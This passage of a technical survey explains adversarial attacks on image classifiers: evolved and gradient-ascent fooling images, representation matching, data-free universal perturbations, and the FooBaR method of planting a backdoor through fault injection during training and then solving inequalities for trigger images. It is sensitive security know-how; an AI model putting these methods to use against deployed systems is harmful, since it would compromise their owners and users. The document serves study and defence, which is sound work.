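Nguyen and colleagues made most of their unrecognisable images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps one champion for each class, the image with the highest confidence so far. At each step it copies a random champion, changes the copy slightly and runs the network on it. If the copy scores higher for any class than that class's champion, it replaces that champion, so the champion for "lizard" may descend from the champion for "starfish". The attacker needs to see only the confidences, so this is a score-based black-box attack in NIST's terms.

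The algorithm encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel value separately and starts from random noise, and its results look like television static. The indirect encoding uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, with functions such as sines and Gaussians that create repetition and symmetry. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used this encoding to breed pictures of recognisable objects, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their images would be recognisable too.

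On LeNet trained on MNIST, both encodings produced images that were classified as each digit with 99.99 per cent confidence, though few looked like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. It did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet has many similar breeds, and an image that resembles one spaniel also raises the logits of the others, so the softmax splits the probability between them.

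Many of the indirectly encoded images contain a feature typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Some images repeat the same feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies, confidence often fell a little, which suggests that AlexNet responds more to parts of objects than to their overall arrangement.

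They also made images by gradient ascent, which is a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, they followed the gradient of the target class's softmax output until the confidence reached 99.99 per cent. The results were also mostly unrecognisable. Adding an L2 penalty made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

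The images transfer to other networks, but with much less confidence. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the images evolved on one of them, but both were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6.1 per cent. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. An attacker who can query several networks can get around this by evolving images to raise the networks' average confidence. With three ImageNet networks, this method produced images with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 classes.

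Retraining on the evolved images gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of them as a 1,001st class and retrained AlexNet. Images newly evolved against the retrained network reached a median confidence of 11.7 per cent, down from 88.1. But the network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images to the extra class, so it had learned the general look of the encoding, and there is little reason to expect the retraining to protect against images made in another way. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining did not help.

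### Why confidence is high far from the training data

A classifier learns the probability of each label given a picture, p(y | x), but not how likely the picture itself is, p(x). Nguyen and colleagues think this is the main reason for their results. Training divides the whole space of pixel values among the classes, so the region labeled "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) adds that these networks have no background class to reject images that show none of the 1,000 objects.

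This explains why an arbitrary pattern gets some label, but not why the confidence is so high. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that high confidence is unavoidable for ReLU networks far enough from the training data. If all the pixel values of almost any picture x are multiplied by a factor α, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1 as α grows.

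The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU switches on or off. These linear regions are convex, which means that the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, and there are finitely many of them. The points αx form a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a convex region it cannot return, so after finitely many crossings it must stay in one last region for good. There the logits are

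z_k(αx) = α v_k·x + a_k,

with a fixed weight vector v_k and constant a_k for each class. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. The softmax gives it the probability

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_k − vⱼ)·x + aⱼ − a_k)), summed over all j ≠ k.

Every (v_k − vⱼ)·x is positive, so every term of the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weight vectors in a region, which should be true of any normally trained network.

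The three-pixel classifier from the earlier examples, g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.2, has one region. Scaling the picture x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) by α gives g(αx) = 0.9α − 0.2. The probability of class A is 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.9998 at α = 10. But at α = 10 the pixel values are (5, 3, 4), which are invalid because they exceed the maximum of 1. The largest valid factor is 2, which gives a probability of 0.83.

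Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, and they tested how much scaling is needed in practice. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received more than 95 per cent confidence. But clipping changes the images drastically. At a factor of 8.1, every original pixel value above 0.12 becomes 1, so most of these images are nearly white.

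An experiment without scaling is closer to what Nguyen and colleagues did. The CIFAR-10 network classified smoothed noise alone with an average confidence of 82.5 per cent. After PGD changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, the average rounded to 100 per cent on all four datasets tested. The resulting images shared no visible structure with the training images.

In radial basis function networks, by contrast, the logits shrink towards zero for inputs far from all the learned centres, so the confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. High confidence on meaningless inputs therefore depends on the classifier's design.

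Training can lower the confidence near the valid range. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including the highest-confidence noise that PGD could find nearby. The average confidence on such noise fell to 16 per cent on MNIST and 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, where 10 per cent is the minimum, and accuracy hardly changed. When the networks were trained on random noise alone, PGD still found images with average confidences of 95 to 99 per cent on three of the four datasets. Even after training with PGD, scaling an image far enough still produced high confidence, because the theorem covers any ReLU network.

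### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues called some of their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. They told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures and, in most experiments, asked them to guess the label.

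In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the indirectly encoded images and chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the rest of the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A bagel-coloured blob is easier to match with "bagel" than with "pinwheel", so the second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the bagel image was "pretzel". Participants still preferred the first choice for 71 per cent of the images. When all 48 labels were on the screen, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63 per cent of the images, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. Agreement was about as high when the question was simply "What is this?".

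For the static images, participants saw a label with five photographs of the object and had to choose the matching image from eight. They did better than chance on all eight images, and for six of them the most common human answer matched the network's. Zhou and Firestone also tested altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and computer models of textured objects. In each case more than 80 per cent of participants did better than chance.

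These results weaken the claim that the patterns mean nothing to people, but people can beat chance and still often disagree with the network. In the first experiment, participants chose the other label about a quarter of the time, while the network was nearly certain. Zhou and Firestone think people would struggle to name the class without a list of options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody mistakes for one, a distinction that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot make. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in Goodfellow's panda, so their findings apply to visible patterns and not to the small perturbations that most attacks use.

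### Matching one picture's internal representation to another's

The second change to the standard problem keeps the limit on the perturbation and replaces the target label with a target for a hidden layer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source picture x and a guide picture x_g from another class. Write φ_k(x) for the list of outputs of layer k. The attacker solves

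minimise ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

The resulting image should look like the source to a person but produce activations similar to the guide's in every layer after k. The objective doesn't include a label, although the guide determines which label to expect. Sabour and colleagues usually set ε to 10 levels out of 255 and used L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues had used to target labels.

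Two different pictures can share a representation. Suppose a layer computes only the two differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. The source (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) gives (0.2, −0.1), and the guide (0.9, 0.6, 0.8) gives (0.3, −0.2). Changing the source to (0.55, 0.25, 0.45) gives exactly the guide's outputs. The pictures differ by up to 0.4 per pixel, but changing each source pixel by 0.05 is enough to match the outputs because they don't depend on overall brightness. CaffeNet, the network that Sabour and colleagues studied most, reduces 154,587 input numbers to 4,096 in its second fully connected layer, FC7, so it has to discard much more information.

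They matched representations at FC7 for 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. CaffeNet never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95 per cent of cases it gave the guide's. Five other trained networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. On average, 54 per cent of the altered pictures also fooled another network, but usually without producing the guide's label, as with most targeted attacks. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues later designed a version of the attack for targeted transfer, which also drives one layer's outputs towards those of a target picture (*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

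An ordinary targeted attack can also produce a matching label, so Sabour and colleagues examined the representations too. At FC7, the altered picture and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71 per cent of cases. They also measured the overlap between the neurons active before and after an attack, dividing the number active both times by the number active at least once. At FC7 the overlap was 12 per cent for representation matching and 39 per cent for an attack on the label. At the fifth convolutional layer it was 33 and 70 per cent. Representation matching therefore replaces most of the activity in the later layers, whereas an attack on the label leaves much of the hidden activity in place and changes the outcome near the end of the network.

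Matching is much harder in early layers. With a limit of 10 levels, the perturbation removed on average 88 per cent of the distance between source and guide at FC7, but only 34 per cent at the second convolutional layer. Raising the limit to 25 levels increased the latter figure to only 55 per cent. The early layers still hold most of the picture's detail, so a change too small to see cannot alter their outputs very much.

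Sabour and colleagues tested whether the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains these results. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture and solved the same problem. The resulting pictures kept at least 80 per cent of the original distance to the guide, so the attack depends on the network's nonlinearity. Training does not seem to be necessary for the attack. In a copy of CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, matching at FC7 again removed 88 per cent of the distance. An untrained network has learned no features, which suggests that the attack mainly exploits how a deep network compresses its input. But an untrained network's outputs are meaningless, so this experiment cannot rule out that training affects which object a network mistakes for another.

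The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the limit until traces of the guide became visible. Adversarial training may also make matching harder. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that it produces approximately invertible representations, from which a picture can be roughly recovered. Two pictures with almost the same representation should then look alike, which would make it hard to match a guide without visible changes. Ilyas and colleagues relied on a related property when they built their filtered training set.

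### Universal perturbations without photographs

Matching needs a source and a guide. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, removed pictures from the objective altogether. They fed the perturbation δ to the network by itself and maximised the activity it caused in the convolutional layers:

minimise −log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) · … · l̄_K(δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε,

where l̄ᵢ is the average output of layer i after its ReLUs and K is the number of layers. If δ makes filters respond strongly to things that are not in the photograph, each layer passes misleading information to the next. The product worked better than a sum. Its logarithm rises by the same amount when a layer's average goes from 1 to 2 as when it goes from 100 to 200, so the optimiser cannot succeed by raising only the most active layer.

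Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the average with the L2 norm and addressed a mismatch between optimisation and attack. The network's input was δ alone during optimisation, with values between −10 and 10, but during the attack it was δ added to a photograph with values from 0 to 255. A ReLU that δ alone switches on may be off when the photograph is present. They therefore added δ during optimisation to random noise with the average and range of real pictures, or to training photographs. The table gives fooling ratios on the ImageNet validation set with a limit of 10 levels.

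| Network | Random perturbation | Fast Feature Fool | New loss, δ alone | With noise | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | – | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |

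The new loss alone is slightly worse than the old one on both large VGG networks, so most of the improvement there comes from the noise. On ResNet-152 the fooling ratio stays below 40 per cent even with the noise. "Data-free" is also a slight overstatement, because Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC to decide when to stop, though an attacker could easily find such photographs.

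Mopuri and Garg argued that perturbations computed without data should depend less on a network's training set. They took perturbations made on ImageNet networks and tested them on the same designs trained to recognise scenes. On VGG-16, the fooling ratio of their method, Fast Feature Fool, changed by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for the older DeepFool-based method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. But Fast Feature Fool started from 47 per cent and the DeepFool-based method from about 78. If both changes were drops, the DeepFool-based perturbation still fooled the scene network more often, about 59 per cent of the time against 43. Weng and colleagues compared six losses, with photographs available to every method, and found that maximising hidden activity transferred worst between designs.

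A clearer advantage is that the same loss works for tasks without a single label per picture. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and researchers score it by how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. Using only the noise in place of data, Mopuri and colleagues made a perturbation that reduced one segmentation network's score from 46.2 to 10.4, while a random perturbation of the same size reduced it to 45.7.

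### Flattening feature maps

Raising activity is an indirect way to destroy information. A feature map is the grid of outputs from one filter, and much of its information lies in the differences between positions. If a map holds the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, adding 4 everywhere leaves the contrast as it was. To remove the contrast, an attacker can minimise the variance of the map,

V = (1/P) Σ_p (a_p − ā)²,

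where a_p is the output at position p, ā is the average and P is the number of positions. The map 1, 1, 1, 1 has the same average as 4, 0, 0, 0 but no longer shows where the filter found anything. An edge detector in the next layer, whose weights add up to zero, would then output only its bias (away from the border of the map).

Flattening feature maps is more useful in earlier layers, where later filters still depend on contrast. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps before computing the logits, so flattening those maps without changing their averages would not change the label. *FDA* (Feature Disruptive Attack, 2019) corrupts the features at every layer.

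### What each objective needs

| Objective | Information about labels | Part of the network | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Confidence in each class | Outputs only | None |
| Gradient ascent on a class | The target class | All weights | The average training picture |
| Matching a representation | None in the loss, but the guide sets the class | Layers up to the matched one | A source and a guide |
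| Maximising activations | None | All convolutional layers | None in the loss |
| Flattening feature maps | None | Layers up to the flattened one | The source |

An attack on a hidden layer can require almost as much knowledge of the network as an attack on its output. In VGG-19, matching the activations of the second fully connected layer requires all but the last layer's parameters, or about 97 per cent of the network's 144 million. Maximising activity in all sixteen convolutional layers requires about 14 per cent. Attacking only the first two requires 38,720 parameters, or less than 0.03 per cent, which helps an attacker who has to recover weights through side channels.

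An attacker who knows only the early layers has more difficulty choosing the resulting label. Flattening or maximising those layers' outputs doesn't need to produce a particular label, but a targeted attack has to bring the image's representation close to that of the target class. This was difficult at the second convolutional layer in the CaffeNet experiments, where a perturbation of 10 levels closed only a third of the distance to the guide image's representation.

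## Faulting ReLUs during training and solving for fooling images

An attacker who knows only the early layers of a network can disrupt them, but has trouble making the network output a chosen label. In *FooBaR*, Breier and colleagues avoid this problem by causing faults during training. They force chosen neurons in an early layer to output zero on some pictures of the target class, so that the network learns to associate those zero outputs with the target label. After training, the attacker causes no more faults and only computes a picture that makes the same neurons output zero. The network should then assign that picture to the target class.

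### The laser experiment

The idea grew out of a hardware experiment. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) ran small networks with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs on a cheap microcontroller. They fired a laser pulse at the chip while it computed one of the activation functions in the hidden layer.

The program for a ReLU first checks the sign of the input. If the input is positive, the program copies it to the output and then jumps past the lines that set the output to zero. In the fault called a ReLU-skip, the pulse made the processor skip that jump, so the program overwrote the correct value with zero.

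The laser caused different faults in other activation functions. Computing the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), or the hyperbolic tangent requires reversing the input's sign at one point, and the laser could make the processor skip that step. This changed a correct sigmoid output y to 1 − y and a correct tanh output y to −y. Faults in the softmax produced either no output or invalid values, so the team could not work out what had gone wrong inside the chip.

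They then simulated these faults on random neurons in the last hidden layer of larger MNIST classifiers, which had 15 to 80 neurons in that layer. To change the label more than half the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the neurons in a sigmoid or tanh layer and at least three-quarters in a ReLU layer. This difference is to be expected, because reversing a sigmoid output sends the next layer a wrong signal, whereas zeroing a ReLU only removes a signal, and has no effect if the output was already zero.

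Skipping ReLUs is therefore a clumsy way to attack a trained network, because it takes many faults for each image and the attacker cannot easily choose the resulting label. *FooBaR* avoids both problems by injecting the faults during training. It uses the instruction-skip fault model from *Physical Security of Deep Learning on Edge Devices*, a follow-up to the laser work.

Physical evidence for training faults is still missing. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier physical experiments on neural networks, including one in which electromagnetic pulses altered activation functions on a more modern chip. Fifteen of the 17 were meant to produce wrong labels, two to extract the model, and none to plant a backdoor.

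### Faulting half of one class

The attacker picks a target class, say the digit 8, and a hidden layer followed by ReLUs. Whenever an 8 enters the network during training, the attacker decides at random whether to inject a fault, which forces the chosen ReLUs to output zero.

The share of target-class pictures to fault, written χ, is a compromise. With χ = 1 and every ReLU in the layer faulted, the network would never learn what an 8 looks like and would fail on ordinary 8s, which the owner would soon notice. Breier and colleagues set χ to 0.5 because it left accuracy almost unchanged and still biased the network enough. They did not test smaller shares.

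Attacking even half of one class requires many faults. MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit, so half a class is about 3,000 pictures in each pass through the data. If the layer has 128 ReLUs and the attacker faults them all, the attack skips roughly 384,000 instructions per pass. Faulting only 12 ReLUs still requires about 36,000 skips.

### Why the faults plant a backdoor

Write a for the list of outputs of the faulted layer. The next layer computes

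u = V a + c,

where V holds its weights and c its biases. When the attacker silences the whole layer, a is zero and u equals c. The later layers depend on the picture only through u, so all faulted pictures produce exactly the same logits, whatever they show.

To see what training does with such a picture, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to u. The chain rule gives

∇_V L = g aᵀ = 0 and ∇_c L = g.

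The weights V receive no gradient because every term in it is multiplied by an output of the faulted layer, and those outputs are zero. The faulted layer's own weights also receive no gradient, provided the backward pass treats the ReLUs as switched off too. Training can therefore reduce the loss on faulted pictures only by changing the biases c and the parameters of the layers after u. Since all of these pictures have the target label, those parameters shift until the network predicts the target class when the faulted layer outputs only zeros.

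Suppose the faulted layer feeds directly into three logits and the third class is the target. If the biases start at (0, 0, 0) and the layer outputs only zeros, each class has a probability of one third. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the biases is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), and a step of size 0.1 changes the biases to about (−0.033, −0.033, 0.067). After 100 steps, the probability of the target class is above 0.9.

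Training on pictures of other classes counteracts these biases, since a bias that favours the third class adds to their loss. But these pictures also activate neurons in the layer, so the network can correct for the bias through V. Suppose the biases are (−1, −1, 2) and a picture of the first class activates one neuron with strength 1. If that neuron's weight to the first logit is 5 and its other weights are 0, the logits are (4, −1, 2). The picture is still classified correctly, while a silent layer still produces the third class. Ordinary pictures rarely silence an entire layer, so learning the backdoor hardly interferes with learning to classify them, and the network can do both without losing accuracy.

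The argument also explains why the attack works with only one target at a time. If the attacker faulted two classes equally often, the loss would be lowest when a silent layer gave each of them a probability of one half. Breier and colleagues likewise note that an attacker with several targets could not control which of them the network predicts.

If the attacker silences only some of the layer's neurons, the derivation is weaker. Let a_R be the outputs of the remaining neurons and V_R their weights. The next layer then computes

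u = V_R a_R + c,

which still depends on the picture. During training that picture always belonged to the target class, so the network learns that target pictures can occur with some neurons silent. It does not necessarily learn that their silence is enough. A fooling image based on an unrelated icon silences the same neurons but activates the others in an unfamiliar way. Whether it gets the target label depends on how much the later layers need the silent neurons to recognise other classes, and only an experiment can settle that.

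### Turning silence into inequalities

To exploit the backdoor, the attacker needs a picture i that silences every faulted neuron, so no faulted ReLU may have a positive input. For each faulted neuron j in the first layer, with weights w_j and bias b_j, the picture must therefore satisfy

w_j·i + b_j ≤ 0.

A completely black picture gives w_j·i = 0 and leaves only the biases, which are usually small. It comes close to silencing the layer, but a defender could easily block it. Breier and colleagues therefore also require the picture to resemble a base pattern x. Every pixel k must stay within a distance d of the base pattern and within the valid range:

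max(x_k − d, 0) ≤ i_k ≤ min(x_k + d, 1).

These conditions do not involve the target class or the later layers. The target class was fixed during training, so the attacker only has to find a picture that meets the conditions.

Take a picture of three pixels and two faulted neurons:

w₁ = (1, −1, 0.5), b₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = (−0.5, 1, −1), b₂ = 0.05.

The base pattern (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) gives the first neuron an input of 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the second an input of −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.75. The second neuron already outputs zero, so the attacker has to switch off the first without switching on the second. A black picture would fail because it gives the neurons inputs of 0.1 and 0.05, which are both positive.

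With d = 0.7, the three pixels may range from 0.1 to 1, from 0 to 0.9 and from 0 to 1. The picture (0.1, 0.6, 0.7) is within these limits and gives

- first neuron: 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.1 = −0.05
- second neuron: −0.05 + 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.05 = −0.10

Both neurons output zero, so this picture is a solution.

With d = 0.3, the first pixel cannot go below 0.5, the second cannot exceed 0.5, and the third cannot go below 0.3. The lowest possible input to the first neuron is then 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. The neuron stays active whatever the attacker does, so the system has no solution.

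The first neuron alone would need d = 0.4, which is its input of 1.0 divided by 2.5, the L1 norm of its weights. This is the L-infinity distance formula for a flat boundary again. But the picture that achieves it, (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), gives the second neuron an input of 0.25. To find what both neurons need, double the first inequality and add the second. The third pixel drops out, leaving

1.5 i₁ − i₂ + 0.25 ≤ 0.

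Even with the first pixel as low as possible and the second as high as possible, this requires 1.25 − 2.5d ≤ 0, so d must be at least 0.5. At d = 0.5, the values (0.3, 0.7, 0.6) solve the system. Faulting a second neuron therefore raises the minimum change from 0.4 to 0.5, even though that neuron initially output zero.

Each inequality divides the space of pictures in two with a flat boundary, and the pixel limits form a box. The solutions are the part of the box on the correct side of every boundary. Breier and colleagues point out that other activation functions would make the search harder because fewer inputs produce the faulted output. A ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, so every picture on one side of its boundary produces that output.

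Martínez-Mejía and colleagues criticise the method because constraint solving is in general NP-complete, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This criticism doesn't apply to the first layer. If pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem is linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty starts with the second layer, whose inputs have passed through other ReLUs that may each be on or off. The conditions are linear for any fixed on/off pattern, but 128 ReLUs allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns. Breier and colleagues also trained networks with faults in deeper layers and found that accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed good, but they did not try to compute fooling images for those networks.

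### Results on a fully connected network

The main experiment used an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, and simulated faults in the first of these layers. Breier and colleagues trained 100 infected models, one for each combination of the ten target digits and ten shares of faulted ReLUs, from 10 to 100 per cent.

They first tried a handwritten digit as the base pattern. With a tenth of the ReLUs faulted, the model classified a modified 4 as a 7 with more than 90 per cent confidence. But some digits already resemble the target, as a 1 resembles a 7, which would favour certain combinations, so they switched to five randomly chosen computer icons. For each model, they computed two images from every icon, with different total brightness requirements, and two more without a base pattern.

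That makes 12 systems of constraints per model and 1,200 in total. The solver found no solution for 34 of them. These failures occurred in models with all 128 ReLUs faulted, where the inequalities are most likely to conflict. Such models account for 120 systems, so the solver failed on more than a quarter of them.

With at least 25 faulted neurons, between 60 and 100 per cent of the fooling images received the target label, with confidence that Breier and colleagues describe as high. They give 10 per cent of the layer as 25 neurons in one place and 12 in another. The layer has 128 neurons, so 12 must be right, and their claim of high success with few faults requires faulting at least 25 neurons, or about 20 per cent of the layer.

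The infected models were between 96.9 and 98 per cent accurate on normal test digits, compared with about 97.3 per cent for the benign model. Accuracy on each digit was also indistinguishable from normal, so an owner who only checks accuracy would not notice the attack.

The success rates are imprecise because the models were tested on only 12 images each. If 8 of 12 independent images succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 90 per cent. The images are also less independent than they look. When the attacker has faulted all 128 ReLUs, every exact solution silences the whole layer and produces the same logits. For a given model, all such images therefore succeed or fail together, so 12 images are no more informative than one.

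The fooling images also differ a great deal from their base patterns. Breier and colleagues used d = 0.7, which was large enough for most systems to have a solution. This limit allows a black pixel to rise to 0.7 and a white one to fall to 0.3, so it does not by itself guarantee that an icon stays visible. In practice the icons were still recognizable, though the noise over them grew heavier as more ReLUs were faulted. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled most MNIST classifiers they tried with changes of 0.25 per pixel and no faults, but they did not aim for a chosen digit.

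Solving one system took between 5 seconds, with 10 per cent of the ReLUs faulted, and a minute, with all of them.

### Results on a convolutional network

The second experiment used a small convolutional network with five filters of 3 by 3 pixels in its first layer. Each filter moves across the digit in steps of two pixels and so produces 14 × 14 = 196 outputs, each followed by a ReLU. Faulting one filter therefore means faulting 20 per cent of the layer's 980 ReLUs. If F is a filter with bias b, the picture has to satisfy

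M·F + b ≤ 0

for each of the 196 patches M that the filter covers. Breier and colleagues trained one infected model for each number of faulted filters, always with 8 as the target.

| Faulted ReLUs | Success rate | Average confidence of successes | Accuracy on normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 97% |
| 20% | 66% | 95% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 60% | No solution | – | 96% |
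| 80% | No solution | – | 97% |
| 100% | No solution | – | 95% |

The success rates correspond to 8 of 12 and 12 of 12 images. With three or more filters, none of the systems had a solution, not even those without a base pattern.

Such a conflict can arise between two filters with opposite weights. If the first requires M·F + b₁ ≤ 0 and the second requires −M·F + b₂ ≤ 0, adding the two gives b₁ + b₂ ≤ 0. If the biases sum to more than zero, no image can satisfy both conditions, however far it is from the base pattern. Real filters are rarely exact opposites, but neighbouring patches overlap, so a single pixel can appear in up to four patches for each filter. Lowering that pixel may bring one output to zero but make another positive. With all five filters faulted, 784 pixels have to satisfy 980 inequalities.

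The experiment covers only one of the ten ways to choose three filters out of five, and a different choice might have worked better. Neurons in a fully connected layer are interchangeable before training, so Breier and colleagues could reasonably fault them in a fixed order. Filters are also interchangeable before training, but the inequalities depend on what each filter has learned.

Where the attack works, it needs little knowledge of the network. Each filter has nine weights and one bias, so the attacker who succeeded with all 12 images used only the 20 parameters of two filters. In the fully connected network, 25 neurons have 19,625 parameters, or about 18 per cent of the total. An attacker who faults that network's entire first layer has to recover about 90 per cent of its parameters.

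### The same procedure on benign models

A benign model might also give such odd pictures the target label, so a high success rate alone does not show that the faults were necessary. As a control, Breier and colleagues applied the procedure to networks trained without faults. They pretended that a certain number of neurons had been faulted, computed 12 images that silence those neurons, and counted how many received the most common label.

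For nine of the ten numbers of silenced neurons tested, the most common label covered between a third and two-thirds of the images. With all 128 neurons silenced, all 12 images received the same label. This follows from the derivation, because a silent layer produces fixed logits in any network. A benign model therefore also gives every such image the same class, but the attacker needs the faults to choose which one.

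These figures understate the difference. The constraints do not specify a target class, and each image gets one label, so the success rate on a benign model averages exactly 10 per cent over the ten targets. Infected models with at least 25 faulted neurons reached 60 to 100 per cent. Most of the success in the fully connected network is due to the faults when the attacker can only silence first-layer neurons.

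The reported confidences are harder to interpret. Breier and colleagues describe the benign models as having very low confidence in these labels, and propose a detection test partly on that basis. They report mean values between 0.023 and 0.092 in nine of the ten settings, and 0.30 in the other. But the probabilities of ten classes add up to 1, so the top class must have a probability of at least 0.1. Nine of the ten figures must therefore be errors or measure something other than confidence in the predicted label. Benign models may well be less confident than infected ones, but we cannot tell from these numbers by how much.

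The control also differs from the paper's own definition of a non-trivial attack, which requires a benign model to give the fooling image a different label. A direct test would feed the images computed for an infected model to its benign counterpart. The procedure as described instead solves new systems for the benign networks. This usefully tests what the attacker could do without faults, but it does not show how often the same image would fool both models.

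The experiments on the convolutional network included no control. The benign models strongly favoured the labels 5 and 8, and these experiments targeted only 8, so some of their successes might have occurred without faults.

Breier and colleagues also did not compare their method with an ordinary targeted attack on the same networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every MNIST digit with random targets, using much smaller changes and no faults, but it needed all the weights. *FooBaR*'s practical advantage is for an attacker who can fault the training run but can later recover only part of the first layer.

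### From simulation to a training run

To simulate the faults, Breier and colleagues wrote the forward and backward passes from scratch so they could replace chosen ReLU outputs with zeros. The simulated attacker never misses a ReLU, hits the wrong one or crashes the machine. With tens of thousands of faults in each pass, even a small error rate would produce many unintended changes, and nobody has tested how these would affect the backdoor or the accuracy.

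The kind of processor also matters. The ReLU-skip relies on a jump in the program, but code can also compute max(0, z) without one. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues note that resetting the register that holds the ReLU's output would have the same effect, and they cite an experiment in which other researchers reset registers this way on hardware running encryption. Forcing a zero output is therefore plausible on other devices, but the attacker would still have to time each fault to coincide with a picture of the right class.

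The experiments are also small. Breier and colleagues did not train networks such as AlexNet or VGG because their code would have taken too long, though they expected the attack to work in the same way. The convolutional results cast doubt on this, because three filters of nine weights each already made the system unsolvable on greyscale digits. The 64 filters in the first layer of VGG-19 are unlikely to be easier to silence together, although an attacker could fault just a few of them.

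The attack is also vulnerable to retraining. If the owner continues training without faults, the weights change, and the old fooling images no longer silence the right neurons. Breier and colleagues conclude that the attacker then loses the ability to cause the wrong label, but this conclusion is certain only for images computed from the old weights. An attacker who recovered the new weights could solve the inequalities again, and success would depend on whether the later layers still assign the target class when the attacked layer is silenced. Ordinary pictures seldom silence a whole layer, so training on them might erase that link only slowly, but no experiment has measured this.

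Hommes and colleagues have since reversed the attack by planting the backdoor in software during training and triggering it with a physical fault when the network is running. The network behaves normally until the fault produces a particular pattern in one of its feature maps, so the input image contains no trigger for a defender to find. They carried this out with electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on a microcontroller running MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, showing that real faults can be precise and repeatable enough to produce a chosen pattern inside a network. However, the attacker needs physical access at the moment of the attack, and faults a single small device rather than a long training run on a server.

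### Attacks that exploit inactive ReLUs

The zero gradient that helps plant the backdoor is also a known problem in normal training. If a ReLU's input is negative on every training picture, the neuron always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient. It may then stay inactive for the rest of training, which researchers call a dying ReLU. A *FooBaR* attacker silences neurons on selected pictures and leaves accuracy intact, while other attackers try to silence them on all pictures so the network learns badly.

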